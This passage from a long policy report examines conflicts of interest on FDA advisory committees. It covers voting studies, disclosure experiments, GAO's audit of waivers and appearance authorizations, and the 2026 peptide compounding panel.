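The advisory board result is stronger. It seems safe to say that these members favored the sponsor more than their colleagues did, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The same method gives an interval of about 1.6 to 15, which corresponds to a voting rate of 64 to 94 percent. Pham-Kanter also tested several kinds of tie, and the largest of several estimates is likely to be somewhat exaggerated.

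In 2007, in the middle of the period, the FDA also switched its panels from sequential to simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines this change. When members voted one after another, those who voted early could sway those who voted later. If a member with ties swayed colleagues without any, the two groups' votes would look more alike, and a comparison between them would understate the effect of ties.

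### The ties that never reach a vote

All of these studies miss the members whom the FDA kept out of meetings, because those members did not vote. By 2024 Lurie had worked at the FDA and become president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which had traced the painkiller panel's ties. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024) told the FDA that its data appeared to show more recusals for conflicts than waivers, and that the conflicts behind the recusals might well be more serious. He compared judging the system by its waivers to judging a sieve by what slipped through.

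The voting studies therefore measure the effect of ties that the FDA considered tolerable at the time. A weak effect could mean that ties rarely matter, or that the FDA succeeded in removing the people whose ties did. Only the second explanation would be a reason to keep the screening. In the 2001–2004 data, however, recusals made up only about 1 percent of members' appearances, so screening is less likely to have hidden an effect in those years.

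Appearance issues are even harder to study, because the FDA does not publish its appearance authorizations. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) tested whether members with such issues voted differently at meetings from 2008 through 2014. According to Lurie, who worked on the study while he was at the FDA, it found no association but was "not highly powered", so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

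Lurie called the result reassuring, and it makes a large bias less likely. But he and his colleagues were FDA staff evaluating their own agency's decisions. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the names of the members who received authorizations. Lurie wants the FDA to publish these issues, partly because journalists and others who discover them tend to report them as undisclosed conflicts.

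### Expertise, selection and bias

As with the painkiller panel, even a large gap in voting could reflect which experts companies hire rather than how the money affects those experts' votes. The experts they hire may also know the field better than their colleagues, which can lead them to vote differently. The voting studies record members' ties and votes, but rarely what members thought before the ties began.

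A cooling-off period may help if payments bias people's judgment, because the influence should fade once the money stops. But if companies are simply hiring people who already agree with them, those people will hold the same views after the period ends, and the agency would do better to balance the panel with members who are more skeptical of the product.

Pham-Kanter's results are hard to explain by expertise alone. Specialists who work for several companies presumably know at least as much as those who work for one, yet the clearest evidence of favorable voting came from members tied only to the sponsor. Selection is much harder to rule out. A company has good reason to fill its advisory board with scientists who believe in its approach, so one would expect selection to be strongest in the group with the 84 percent rate.

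Better evidence that company spending changes doctors' behavior comes from outside the panels. The Upshot described a study of doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85 percent said that accepting such invitations would not influence their use of the drugs. The doctors' prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled afterward, far more than the national increase. Because the researchers compared the same doctors before and after the trips, a fixed liking for the companies can't easily explain the change. The doctors may have learned something useful at the symposia, and prescribing differs from voting on a panel. Still, the study suggests that people are poor judges of what influences them, so it is hard to rely much on the denials from members of the painkiller panel.

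Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, tried to take members' expertise into account. Using the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, they found a consistent but weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval. Using a broader measure, they found a statistically significant tendency for them to vote against it. Members' characteristics, including their level of expertise, predicted votes better than financial conflicts did. In an earlier version of the article, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, they also listed links to advocacy groups among the characteristics that pushed votes in either direction.

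The change of sign shows that the result depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. A narrow measure mainly counts interests that the FDA considered relevant to the product, while a broad one probably also includes people with long experience of working with industry, who may be harder to impress. If so, a rule that treats every past contact with industry as a conflict would remove some of the panel's toughest critics of new drugs.

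Cooper and Golec also found that panels voted for approval more often after Congress in effect excluded members with financial conflicts in 2007. If ties had strongly pushed members toward approval, one would expect approval votes to have become less frequent. But the finding is weak evidence that excluding those members caused the increase, because the FDA changed its voting procedure in the same year and the drugs under review may also have changed.

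### Checking votes against later events

A bias matters most if it leads panels to give wrong advice, so researchers have also looked for ways to judge whether advice was correct. In *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks*, Golec and Cooper (2015) compared more than 5,700 votes from 316 meetings with the FDA's eventual decisions and with movements in the sponsors' share prices.

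Members with conflicts were about 40 percent less likely than other members to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. The researchers took this as a sign that conflicted members give better advice, but a bias in favor of approval could produce the same result. If the FDA approves seven drugs out of ten, a member who always votes yes agrees with all seven approvals and disagrees with all three rejections. A fair test has to count disagreements with both approvals and rejections. The researchers' best answer is that conflicts in their data were associated with a slightly lower tendency to recommend approval, which is evidence against a simple bias in favor of companies.

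The FDA's decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging a panel's advice because the advice can influence them, so a panel will seem right whenever the agency follows it.

The share price test has a different weakness, which is that it can miss bias that investors expected. It counts a recommendation that surprised investors as probably mistaken, on the theory that they had already judged the evidence well. Panels with at least one conflicted member made up 55 percent of the sample but only 42 percent of the approval recommendations that surprised investors. But investors are trying to predict what the panel will do, and they can look up its members' ties as easily as anyone else. A biased vote that they predicted would not surprise them, so the test would not count it as mistaken.

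The institute that published the report is part of a law and economics center at George Mason University that takes corporate donations. An assistant general counsel at Pfizer sat on the board that reviews the institute's reports. Lurie worked for a group campaigning for stricter rules. Much of the research on conflicts of interest therefore comes from people and institutions with a stake in the answer, though this does not make the institute's numbers or Lurie's wrong.

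A more ambitious approach is to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference abstract, proposed a statistical model for this, using members' degrees, age, fields and scientific work along with their ties. The idea is that a skilled member will vote yes more often for good drugs than for bad ones, while a biased member will vote yes too often for both. To tell the two apart, researchers need a reasonable way to infer which drugs were good. They also need enough votes by the same people, but many panel members vote at only a few meetings.

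### How often ties would change the result

Lurie and colleagues found that removing every voter with a conflict would not have changed the outcome at any of the 76 meetings they studied. In the larger sample, Ackerley and colleagues found that it would have changed the outcome at seven of the 139 meetings where someone had a conflict. Four of those changes turned a majority into a tie, two broke a tie, and one reversed the result. The reversed vote was in May 2007, when a panel voted 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. Since removing the members with conflicts would have reversed that vote, they must have included at least four more supporters than opponents.

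Removing members with conflicts usually made the margin less favorable to the product, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. If a panel votes 12–0 for a drug, removing any two members shrinks the margin, whatever their finances. In the larger sample, removing everyone with a conflict made the margin less favorable at 91 meetings and more favorable at 36. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, the numbers were 38 and 27. Some of the remaining gap probably doesn't reflect bias either, since a panel with more supporters than opponents is more likely to lose a supporter when any member is removed.

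The small number of reversals fits the size of the effects. Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Kanter, later estimated that members with a tie to the sponsor were about 10 percentage points more likely overall to support it, AJMC reported. The median drug committee in Lurie's sample had 9 members and 4 voting consultants, and in Pham-Kanter's data about 13 percent of the people at a typical meeting had a conflict, which makes about 1.7 people on a panel of 13. If each is 10 points more likely to support the sponsor, the sponsor gains an average of 0.17 votes per meeting, or about one extra vote every six meetings. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the conflicts were with competitors.

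A small average effect can still matter in close votes, which are also when independent advice is most useful to the FDA. One extra vote in six meetings makes no difference when panels vote 11–2, but it can decide a 7–6 vote. On the painkiller panel, nearly a third of the members had reported ties, and two of the votes were close.

Ties could also affect a panel's discussion, since a respected specialist with ties might persuade colleagues who have none. Removing only the specialist's vote would not undo that. Lurie and colleagues tested for this effect by checking whether panels with a larger share of conflicted members were more favorable to the sponsor's drug. They found no significant relationship, though with 76 meetings they could have missed a small one.

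Members of the public who speak at meetings also try to influence the panel. Of the 771 who spoke at the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, at least 37 percent had a financial conflict, a higher rate than among the voters. On 47 occasions a sponsor had flown the speaker in. The FDA encouraged these speakers to disclose their ties but did not require it. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) argues that the FDA has also given too little attention to patient and consumer representatives on its panels, some of whom belong to groups that companies fund.

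Even when a vote changes, the FDA may not follow it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared panel recommendations with the agency's actions from 2008 through 2015. According to RAPS, which covers regulatory affairs, the agency's action differed from the panel's advice after 13 of 27 meetings that involved safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals. The panels' conflicts did not predict whether the FDA departed from their advice. The study therefore gives no sign that FDA staff discounted the votes of panels with more conflicts, although staff may have thought the conflicts too minor to matter.

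### Disclosure in the laboratory

When the FDA grants a waiver, it publishes the conflict and leaves the public to adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited about 150 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in several jars after seeing them briefly from a distance. Others were advisers, who could examine the jars up close and sent each estimator a suggested value.

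Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers varied how the advisers earned their money and what the estimators knew about it:

- Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, so they had no conflict.
- Some earned more when the guess was high, and the estimators did not know this.
- Some earned more when the guess was high, and the estimators were aware of it.

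Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' average guesses were roughly $14, $17 and $18, respectively.

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and guessed further below it. But disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4, and the estimators increased their discount by less than $3, so their guesses ended up more than $1 higher than without disclosure. Disclosure reduced the estimators' earnings and increased the advisers' earnings.

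The paper gives two reasons why disclosure might make advisers exaggerate more. Advisers who expect to be discounted may raise their figure to compensate. They may also feel morally free to look after their own interests because the other person has been warned. Estimators have trouble correcting for either effect, partly because a number people have just heard tends to pull their own estimate toward it, even when they distrust the source.

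Disclosure can also put social pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice now seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, or denying the adviser a benefit they both knew about. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

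The advisers in the coin experiment could not choose how they were paid. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments with real money in which some advisers could refuse the conflict. The task was to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Advisers saw the whole grid, while the person they advised saw only a small part of it. Advisers with a choice could take a payment that rewarded either accurate estimates or high ones.

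More advisers turned down a payment that would give them a conflict of interest when they had to disclose their choice. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers liked being able to declare that they had no conflict. On this evidence, disclosure is better at encouraging advisers to avoid conflicts than at helping others correct for existing ones.

### How far the experiments apply to panels

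Disclosure should do less harm on panels than it did among the students, because panel members have professional reputations and usually explain their votes in public, in front of other experts who can challenge them. They also vote yes or no, so they can't add another $4 to an estimate as the students could, though they can still overstate the case for a drug during the discussion. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* that disclosure can even make advice less biased when advisers belong to a profession with a strong norm of putting the client first. Scientists advising a government may have a comparable norm.

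The FDA is also in a much better position than the estimators. Its staff have reviewed the trial data, so they can check a member's claims instead of guessing how much to discount them. An official announces the conflicts, which should reduce the pressure people feel when an adviser discloses them in person, and the agency decides later. Patients and doctors who hear about a vote in the news are more like the estimators. They can learn that a member owned $40,000 of stock, but they have no good way to tell how much this affected the vote.

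In practice, disclosure is more likely to deter conflicts that experts can easily avoid. A professor can sell shares or turn down a speaking fee before joining a panel. Giving up a research grant that pays a laboratory's staff is harder, and an expert can't undo last year's consulting. Participants in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments chose whether to have a conflict just before giving advice, while most academics form their ties years before they know which product they will be asked to judge.

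The 2006 study provides a rough test of whether disclosure deters conflicts of interest at the FDA. From January 2002, new draft guidance required members at meetings about specific products to disclose the type and dollar range of each conflict, and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Compliance soon reached 94 percent or more, but Lurie and colleagues found that the change had little effect on how often members had conflicts or how often the FDA recused them.

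That may be because the guidance did not require the FDA to disclose the fact most likely to embarrass someone, the name of the competitor. Members could comply fully without the audience learning which competitor was paying them, and the share of conflicts for which officials gave the name fell from 54 percent to 1 percent.

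## How the FDA screens its advisers now

When the FDA grants a waiver, it normally publishes the name of the company in which the panel member has a stake, even if that company competes with the sponsor. It reveals much less about how it decides who gets a waiver. The agency withdrew its guidance on those decisions in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, when GAO published its audit of the screening process. The audit also found that the FDA relies on members to report their own ties, and that it has looser rules for the guests and members of the public who speak at meetings.

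### One adviser's route to a meeting

In January 2025 the FDA's committee on anesthetics and painkillers met to discuss condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The FDA invited John Kirkpatrick, an orthopedic surgeon at the Orlando Veterans Affairs Medical Center, as a temporary voting member. He owned shares in two competing firms.

Before a meeting, each member fills in a confidential form. Most use the FDA's own form, though government employees such as Kirkpatrick may use a similar one from the Office of Government Ethics. On the FDA's form, members list investments, jobs, consulting, grants and contracts linked to the meeting topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. They also list other relationships that might look like conflicts. For paid talks, writing and expert witness work, they need to cover only the past 12 months.

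Staff in the FDA's ethics office review the form. If they find a problem, they and the center that called the meeting, in this case the drug center, decide whether to recuse the member or seek permission for the member to take part. A third office helps obtain the approvals. The drug center therefore has a say in whether its own need for an expert justifies an exception, although it can't grant one alone.

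Small shareholdings don't need a waiver. The 2009 edition of the ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations lets a member own up to $25,000 of publicly traded stock in companies that a decision would affect but that are not parties to it. The limit includes shares owned by a spouse or minor children. In the Code's example, an FDA adviser may help review a new lung cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug. Kirkpatrick's two holdings together were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, so he needed a waiver. If they had been worth $24,000, he could have taken part without one, and the FDA would not have had to disclose the shares publicly.

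Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, issued the waiver on December 20, 2024. Because Kirkpatrick was a regular government employee, Califf had to use the (b)(1) test and find that the shares were not too substantial. The need for the member is only one factor in that judgment. Califf noted that Kirkpatrick would be one of two surgeons on the panel, and that the panel needed both an orthopedic surgeon and a neurosurgeon "for fair balance" (*Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Meeting*, Califf, 2024). He meant a mix of specialties, whereas the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a balance of viewpoints.

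The finding about the shares seems reasonable. According to GAO, the shares made up less than 5 percent of Kirkpatrick's investments outside real estate, which implies that those investments exceeded $500,000. If approval of condoliase had cut the price of both stocks by 10 percent, he would have lost at most $5,000, or less than half a percent of those investments. His financial interest was in opposing the drug, and the studies of FDA votes give little reason to expect members with ties to competitors to vote against a drug. But judging a holding by its share of a member's wealth favors rich members, because the same stock would be a much larger fraction of a younger researcher's savings.

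The FDA posted Kirkpatrick's waiver on December 23, which was 18 days before the meeting and met the 15-day deadline. The template for these notices in the FDA's 2014 guidance lists the type of interest, the company's name, whether it is the sponsor or a competitor, and a dollar range. The agency can leave out the company's name if it would reveal confidential business information. Members must acknowledge in writing that the FDA will publish these details, and those who refuse can't take part. At the start of the January meeting, officials announced who had received the waiver and why. The transcript, which the FDA releases within 90 days, includes this statement.

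### How often the FDA finds conflicts

GAO examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held from June 2018 to May 2025. It also compiled figures for the drug center's other committees through September 2024. The cancer-drug committee had by far the most recusals and waivers.

| | Opioid committees | Cancer-drug committee | All other drug committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 17 | 26 | 81 |
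| Invitations to members | 496 | 673 | 1,893 |
| Recusals | 15 (3.0%) | 57 (8.5%) | 66 (3.5%) |
| Waivers | 1 (0.2%) | 24 (3.6%) | 27 (1.4%) |
| Waivers as a share of recusals and waivers combined | 6% | 30% | 29% |

The recusal and waiver percentages are shares of invitations. On the opioid committees, the FDA also granted seven appearance authorizations, or 1.4 percent of invitations. It does not publish comparable figures for each of the other committees.

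The last row suggests that the FDA was no more lenient toward cancer specialists than toward most other drug experts. It waived about 30 percent of the conflicts in both groups, but it found them more than twice as often among the cancer specialists. Cancer specialists probably have more conflicts because many of them run trials for drug companies, and many companies sell or are developing competing treatments. The comparison is rough, since the recusals include members who withdrew voluntarily.

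For some meetings, the FDA had little room to be stricter about conflicts. In February 2021 it contacted 22 people to serve at a meeting of the cancer-drug committee. Nine did not take part because of potential financial conflicts, and three for other reasons. Four of the ten who attended had waivers. So at least 13 of the 22 had a potential conflict, and refusing the four waivers would have left a panel of six. At a three-day meeting that April, 11 of the 44 people contacted did not take part because of potential conflicts, and six of the 21 who attended had waivers.

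The FDA granted 26 conflict-of-interest waivers in fiscal year 2021, up from nine the year before, according to its report to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2021's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. The agency attributed 14 of them to three meetings for which few experts were available. Another six went to one member of the vaccine committee, who attended six meetings on COVID-19.

The report's entries for individual meetings add up to 73 people who did not take part because of potential conflicts, but its total row gives 61. GAO noted that the FDA had found some inaccuracies in its own annual reports, though GAO's auditors judged the data sound enough for their purposes.

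### The ten-step test the FDA withdrew

Until 2019 anyone could look up how the FDA was supposed to make these decisions. The FDA's 2008 guidance gave staff ten steps:

1. Decide whether the meeting concerns specific companies or an identifiable class, such as an industry. If not, everyone may take part.
2. Decide whether the outcome could directly and predictably affect any organization's finances. If not, everyone may take part.
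3. List the products and companies it could affect, and send the list to each member with the disclosure form.
4. Check whether the member has a financial interest in anything on the list, counting the interests of family, employers and others that the law attributes to the member.
5. Decide whether the meeting would directly and predictably affect that interest.
6. Check whether an exemption applies, such as the one for small shareholdings.
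7. Check whether the conflict is of a kind that the FDA never waives.
8. Add up the interests of the member, spouse and minor children. If they exceed $50,000, the FDA will not ordinarily grant a waiver.
9. Decide whether the committee needs the member for "essential expertise".
10. Apply the (b)(1) or (b)(3) test in section 208.

While Congress limited the number of waivers, staff also had to check that a new one would not exceed the limit.

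The FDA acknowledged that this policy was stricter than the law. For example, it would not grant a waiver to an outside expert who was leading the sponsor's trial of the drug under review, or a competitor's trial of a drug for the same condition, although the legal tests contain no such absolute ban. At step 9, staff usually had to document a search for someone equally qualified with less of a conflict, so claiming that the member was useful was not enough to justify a waiver.

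The $50,000 limit was less strict than it looks because staff counted only one year's income from consulting and other continuing work. In the guidance's example, a $100,000 contract over five years counts as $20,000. By the same method, a member's $240,000 contract over five years would have counted as $48,000, which is under the limit.

Kirkpatrick's shares would also have passed step 8, so under the old procedure his case would have depended largely on whether the panel could find another suitable surgeon. But in 2012 Congress removed the "essential expertise" requirement from the law when it repealed the limit on waivers. The FDA could keep the requirement as its own policy, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

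FDA officials told GAO that they withdrew the guidance to update it for the 2012 law and other policy changes. That law also requires the FDA to publish guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that don't legally disqualify them. More than 13 years later, the agency had not published it. In July 2025 officials said they had a draft under internal review but gave no date for publishing it.

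GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for replacing its 2008 guidance and, in the meantime, post whatever information its staff use now. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed. GAO's online tracker still listed both recommendations as open in May 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a replacement since. The FDA had good reason to revise the guidance, but little reason to withdraw it before a new version was ready. It could have left the old version online with a note about the steps that no longer applied.

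### Past ties and unpublished permissions

Under the 2008 guidance, only an interest that the member still held could be a financial conflict. A surgeon whose consulting contract with the sponsor ended a month before the meeting might have no financial conflict and need no waiver. The FDA could still treat the old contract as an appearance issue, but if it then let the surgeon take part, it would not publish the authorization.

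Officials told GAO that the FDA granted 123 appearance authorizations from fiscal 2018 through 2024, including 87 to members of drug committees. By comparison, it granted 51 waivers for drug committees over a slightly shorter period.

The FDA published its general policy on appearance issues in *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation in FDA Advisory Committees*, a 2016 draft that it has never made final. According to GAO, the draft explains when a tie more than a year old may still raise doubts and what the FDA considers before authorizing a member to participate. The public can read these criteria but not the individual decisions. For financial conflicts, the FDA publishes the waivers but no longer publishes the procedure behind them.

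An adviser's old financial ties to a company can be large. KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties With Company* reported that ten advisers had taken payments from Abbott or done research it had funded, and that the FDA had not disclosed these ties. A federal database linked one of them to hundreds of payments totaling almost $200,000. Under the current system, outsiders can't easily tell whether the FDA knew about the payments and decided they didn't matter, or didn't know about them.

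FDA officials told GAO that they do not check members' forms against other sources because they consider those sources unreliable or not directly relevant. They are partly right, because a database of past payments won't show whether a member owns stock or still has a contract. But staff could use it to find payments a member forgot to mention, and then ask about them. The searches would take little effort, since journalists already do them after the meetings.

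### Speakers and patient representatives

The FDA also invites guest speakers to present research at panel meetings, and they must disclose their ties as a condition of the invitation. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can withdraw the invitation or let the guest speak without a formal waiver, provided the guest acknowledges the tie at the meeting. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests. Some had taken consulting fees from drug companies. GAO found that even the FDA's internal manual does not explain how staff decide which conflicts are acceptable.

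A looser rule for guests makes some sense because they don't vote. The panel may want to hear from the scientist who knows a trial best, even if a company paid for the trial. But guests can influence how others vote. Two of the ten researchers and public-interest groups GAO interviewed did not know that the FDA had any conflict policy for guests.

Disclosure is still voluntary for members of the public who speak at panel meetings. At the opioid meetings, they made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations, and most of those statements reported no financial interest. Several speakers said that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or asked them to speak.

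Most of these speakers support the drug, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*, which described a study of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Nearly half came from patients and their families, who may favor a new treatment because they need one, regardless of who paid for their trip. At a 2015 meeting on Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, speakers seem to have followed the FDA's advice on disclosure, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* noted. But critics still worried that the testimony had swayed the panel in favor of a drug the FDA had rejected twice.

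Patient and consumer representatives sit on the panel itself. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, describes a 2026 study by two of the center's researchers, Kanter and Mankowitz, of nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 FDA committees from 2013 to 2022. At nearly 40 percent of the meetings, at least one representative had active ties to an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review.

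The rates varied widely between committees. A consumer representative had such ties at 89 percent of meetings on nervous system drugs, 67 percent on gastrointestinal drugs, 61 percent on heart and kidney drugs and 53 percent on arthritis drugs. The highest rate for patient representatives was 52 percent, on the heart and kidney committee.

The ties often went undisclosed, perhaps because the FDA's forms do not emphasize them. The law on financial conflicts also does not cover them well. A representative may earn nothing from a drug company but help run a patient group that depends on the company's donations. The group might lose that support if the representative voted against the company's drug, even though the panel's decision itself might not directly affect the group's finances. Such ties would probably count as appearance issues, so the FDA would not publish any authorization.

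The study measured financial ties but did not look at votes, so it does not show that the donations influenced anyone. The 11 percent figure is more worrying than the 40 percent because it concerns money from a company with a direct stake in the meeting. That problem is also easier to fix, since the FDA could ask each representative whether the sponsor funds the group.

The National Center for Health Research, which has testified to the FDA about its committees, complained that many consumer representatives have strong industry ties and cannot analyze scientific data. If so, the FDA may be filling seats meant for independent critics with people who lack the independence and skill to challenge the evidence.

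### Payments after the vote

A company can also pay an adviser after the meeting, when the adviser no longer has a form to fill in. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, Piller (2018) examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it approved from 2008 to 2014. He used 2013 to 2016 records from a federal database in which companies report payments to doctors. Most of the doctors later received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of the drugs they had voted on or from competitors.

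Of the 107, 41 received nothing, 26 received no more than $10,000, 14 received between $10,000 and $100,000, 19 received between $100,000 and $1 million, and 7 received more than $1 million.

These payments don't show that companies were rewarding votes, since many of these doctors would probably have received industry money anyway. A better test would compare doctors who voted for a drug with those who voted against it, or with similar specialists who never served. But an adviser who expects to work with a company has some reason not to offend it, even if the company hasn't made an offer.

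The FDA's rules cover only part of this problem. According to BioSpace's *Investigation Examines Big Pharma Payments to FDA Advisers*, the agency said in response to the investigation that members must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they only anticipate. More disclosure before the meeting would not help much, since a member can't report a contract that does not yet exist. A ban on taking money from the sponsor for a year or two after the vote would address the problem more directly, though it might make recruitment harder, especially for the cancer-drug committee.

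### Industry representatives and expert panels

In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced the removal of industry representatives from advisory committees, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. A legal exception covers committees that advise on the approval of new drugs, so the representatives stay on the panels where a sponsor has the most at stake. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committee Misperceptions Abound … At HHS* suggested that losing the representatives elsewhere might be a minor loss if it settled the health secretary's concerns about conflicts.

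Removing the representatives probably does little to make panels more independent. They don't vote, and everyone at the meeting knows whom they speak for. They can still influence the discussion, but the other panel members can allow for that more easily than for a colleague's old consulting contract that they have never heard about.

The FDA also consults its committees much less often than it used to. It consulted them on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 but only 6 percent in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. When the agency does not call a committee, it avoids the risk of conflicted advisers, but the public loses the chance to hear outside experts question the evidence.

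FDA officials treat the five "expert panels" of 2025 as outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Yet the agency's website describes them as independent scientists who review evidence, evaluate health risks and recommend regulatory action, which is very close to what an advisory committee does. In *FDA Expert Panels May Exploit A Legal 'Loophole,' Atty Says* (Albarazi, 2026), a lawyer suggested that the FDA may be exploiting a gap in the law. GAO did not review the panels, so its audit provides no evidence on how the FDA screened their members.

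If the FDA is right about the law, it does not have to balance the viewpoints on these panels or follow the Act's rules on open meetings and detailed minutes. Section 208 would still apply to any panelist the agency appointed as a government employee, but not to a scientist who took part only as an invited guest.

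## The FDA's 2026 peptide panel

In July 2026 an FDA committee recommended letting pharmacies prepare six unapproved drugs, although the agency's own scientists had advised against all of them. Eight of the committee's 11 regular voting members had joined in June, and journalists found that at least seven panelists had financial ties to businesses that make, sell or promote such drugs. The conflict-of-interest rules probably allowed most of this. They restrict members' financial interests but do little to stop an official from filling a committee with people who already agree with him.

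### What the FDA asked

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Wellness clinics and websites sell injectable peptides to people who hope to build muscle, heal injuries or look younger. Some of the supply comes from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients. Under section 503A of the federal drug law, these pharmacies may use an ingredient only if it is part of an FDA-approved drug, has a quality standard in the United States Pharmacopeia, or appears on the FDA's 503A bulks list.

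None of the seven peptides the committee considered was in an approved drug or had such a standard, so pharmacies could use them legally only if the FDA put them on the list. In 2023 the agency had classed them as possible safety risks. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, calls himself a "big fan" of peptides and had vowed to overturn the restrictions. The people and groups that had nominated the peptides withdrew their nominations without explanation before the meeting, but the FDA went ahead on its own initiative.

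FDA staff recommended against all seven peptides. They reviewed BPC-157, one of the most popular, as a treatment for ulcerative colitis. The only trial they found was described in a conference abstract and involved 46 people who took the drug as an enema (Semuels, 2026, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*). They found no human studies of another peptide, KPV.

The staff were also unsure what some of the products contained. Snow, Palmer and Bass (2026) reported from the meeting, in *The PEPTIDE-L Wave Rolls On! PCAC Adds Two More Bulk Drug Substances*, that TB-500 usually refers to a chain of 17 amino acids but that the exact sequence varies between vendors. A doctor who prescribes it may therefore not know what the patient will receive.

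### The new members

The question went to the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee, which had only three voting members before the FDA expanded it, according to DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026). Earlier versions of the committee were mostly academics from universities including Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, and had voted against several peptides. In June the FDA added eight people nominated by Kennedy's office.

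Most of the newcomers worked in the business. ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) described three of them:

- Haleem Mohammed runs clinics in Florida that sell peptide injections, as part of a national chain.
- Gabriel Alizaidy charges $500 for "peptide and hormone" consultations and promotes BPC-157 to thousands of followers on social media.
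- Bobby Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator, is a pharmacist at his family's business, which sells compounded drugs. His mother, a member of Congress, had written to Kennedy asking him to relax FDA restrictions.

PBS NewsHour's *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access to 6 out of 7* (2026) reported that at least seven panelists had financial ties to the peptide industry. OrthoAtlanta's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* cites The Times as reporting that six of the eight new members had sold peptide products. The higher figure includes people whose ties came through pharmacies or consulting.

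A week before the meeting, The Washington Post reported that some FDA officials had also raised concerns internally about the new members' commercial conflicts (cited in Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy heads, responded that all members had passed the usual ethics review and that it had dropped candidates who could not.

In the week of the meeting, the FDA added eight temporary voting members, including academics with no connection to the industry. But according to the FDA's *Meeting Roster* (2026), five of the eight could vote on only one or two of the peptides, so no more than four of the eight took part in any vote. The June appointees still had a majority of the votes on six of the seven peptides and half the votes on the other.

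### The votes

The committee backed every peptide except emideltide. It voted separately on two chemical forms of each, with the same result both times.

| Peptide | Uses the FDA reviewed | Yes–no–abstain | June appointees among eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8–6–1 | 8 of 15 |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammatory conditions | 8–6–1 | 8 of 15 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8–6–1 | 8 of 15 |
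| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis | 7–5–2 | 8 of 14 |
| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, chronic insomnia, narcolepsy | 6–7–1 | 7 of 14 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7–4–1 | 7 of 12 |
| Semax | Cerebral ischemia, migraine, trigeminal neuralgia | 8–5–1 | 8 of 14 |

Published accounts disagree about the vote count for MOTS-c. DLA Piper gives 8–6–1, while *PEPTIDE-L WAVE! PCAC Approves Four Bulk Drug Substances for the 503A List* (Palmer, Snow and Bass, 2026) gives 7–5–2. The roster supports 7–5–2, because only 14 people could vote on MOTS-c and 8–6–1 adds up to 15. Minutes or a transcript would settle the question, but the FDA's web page for the meeting, *July 23-24, 2026* (2026), listed neither in late October.

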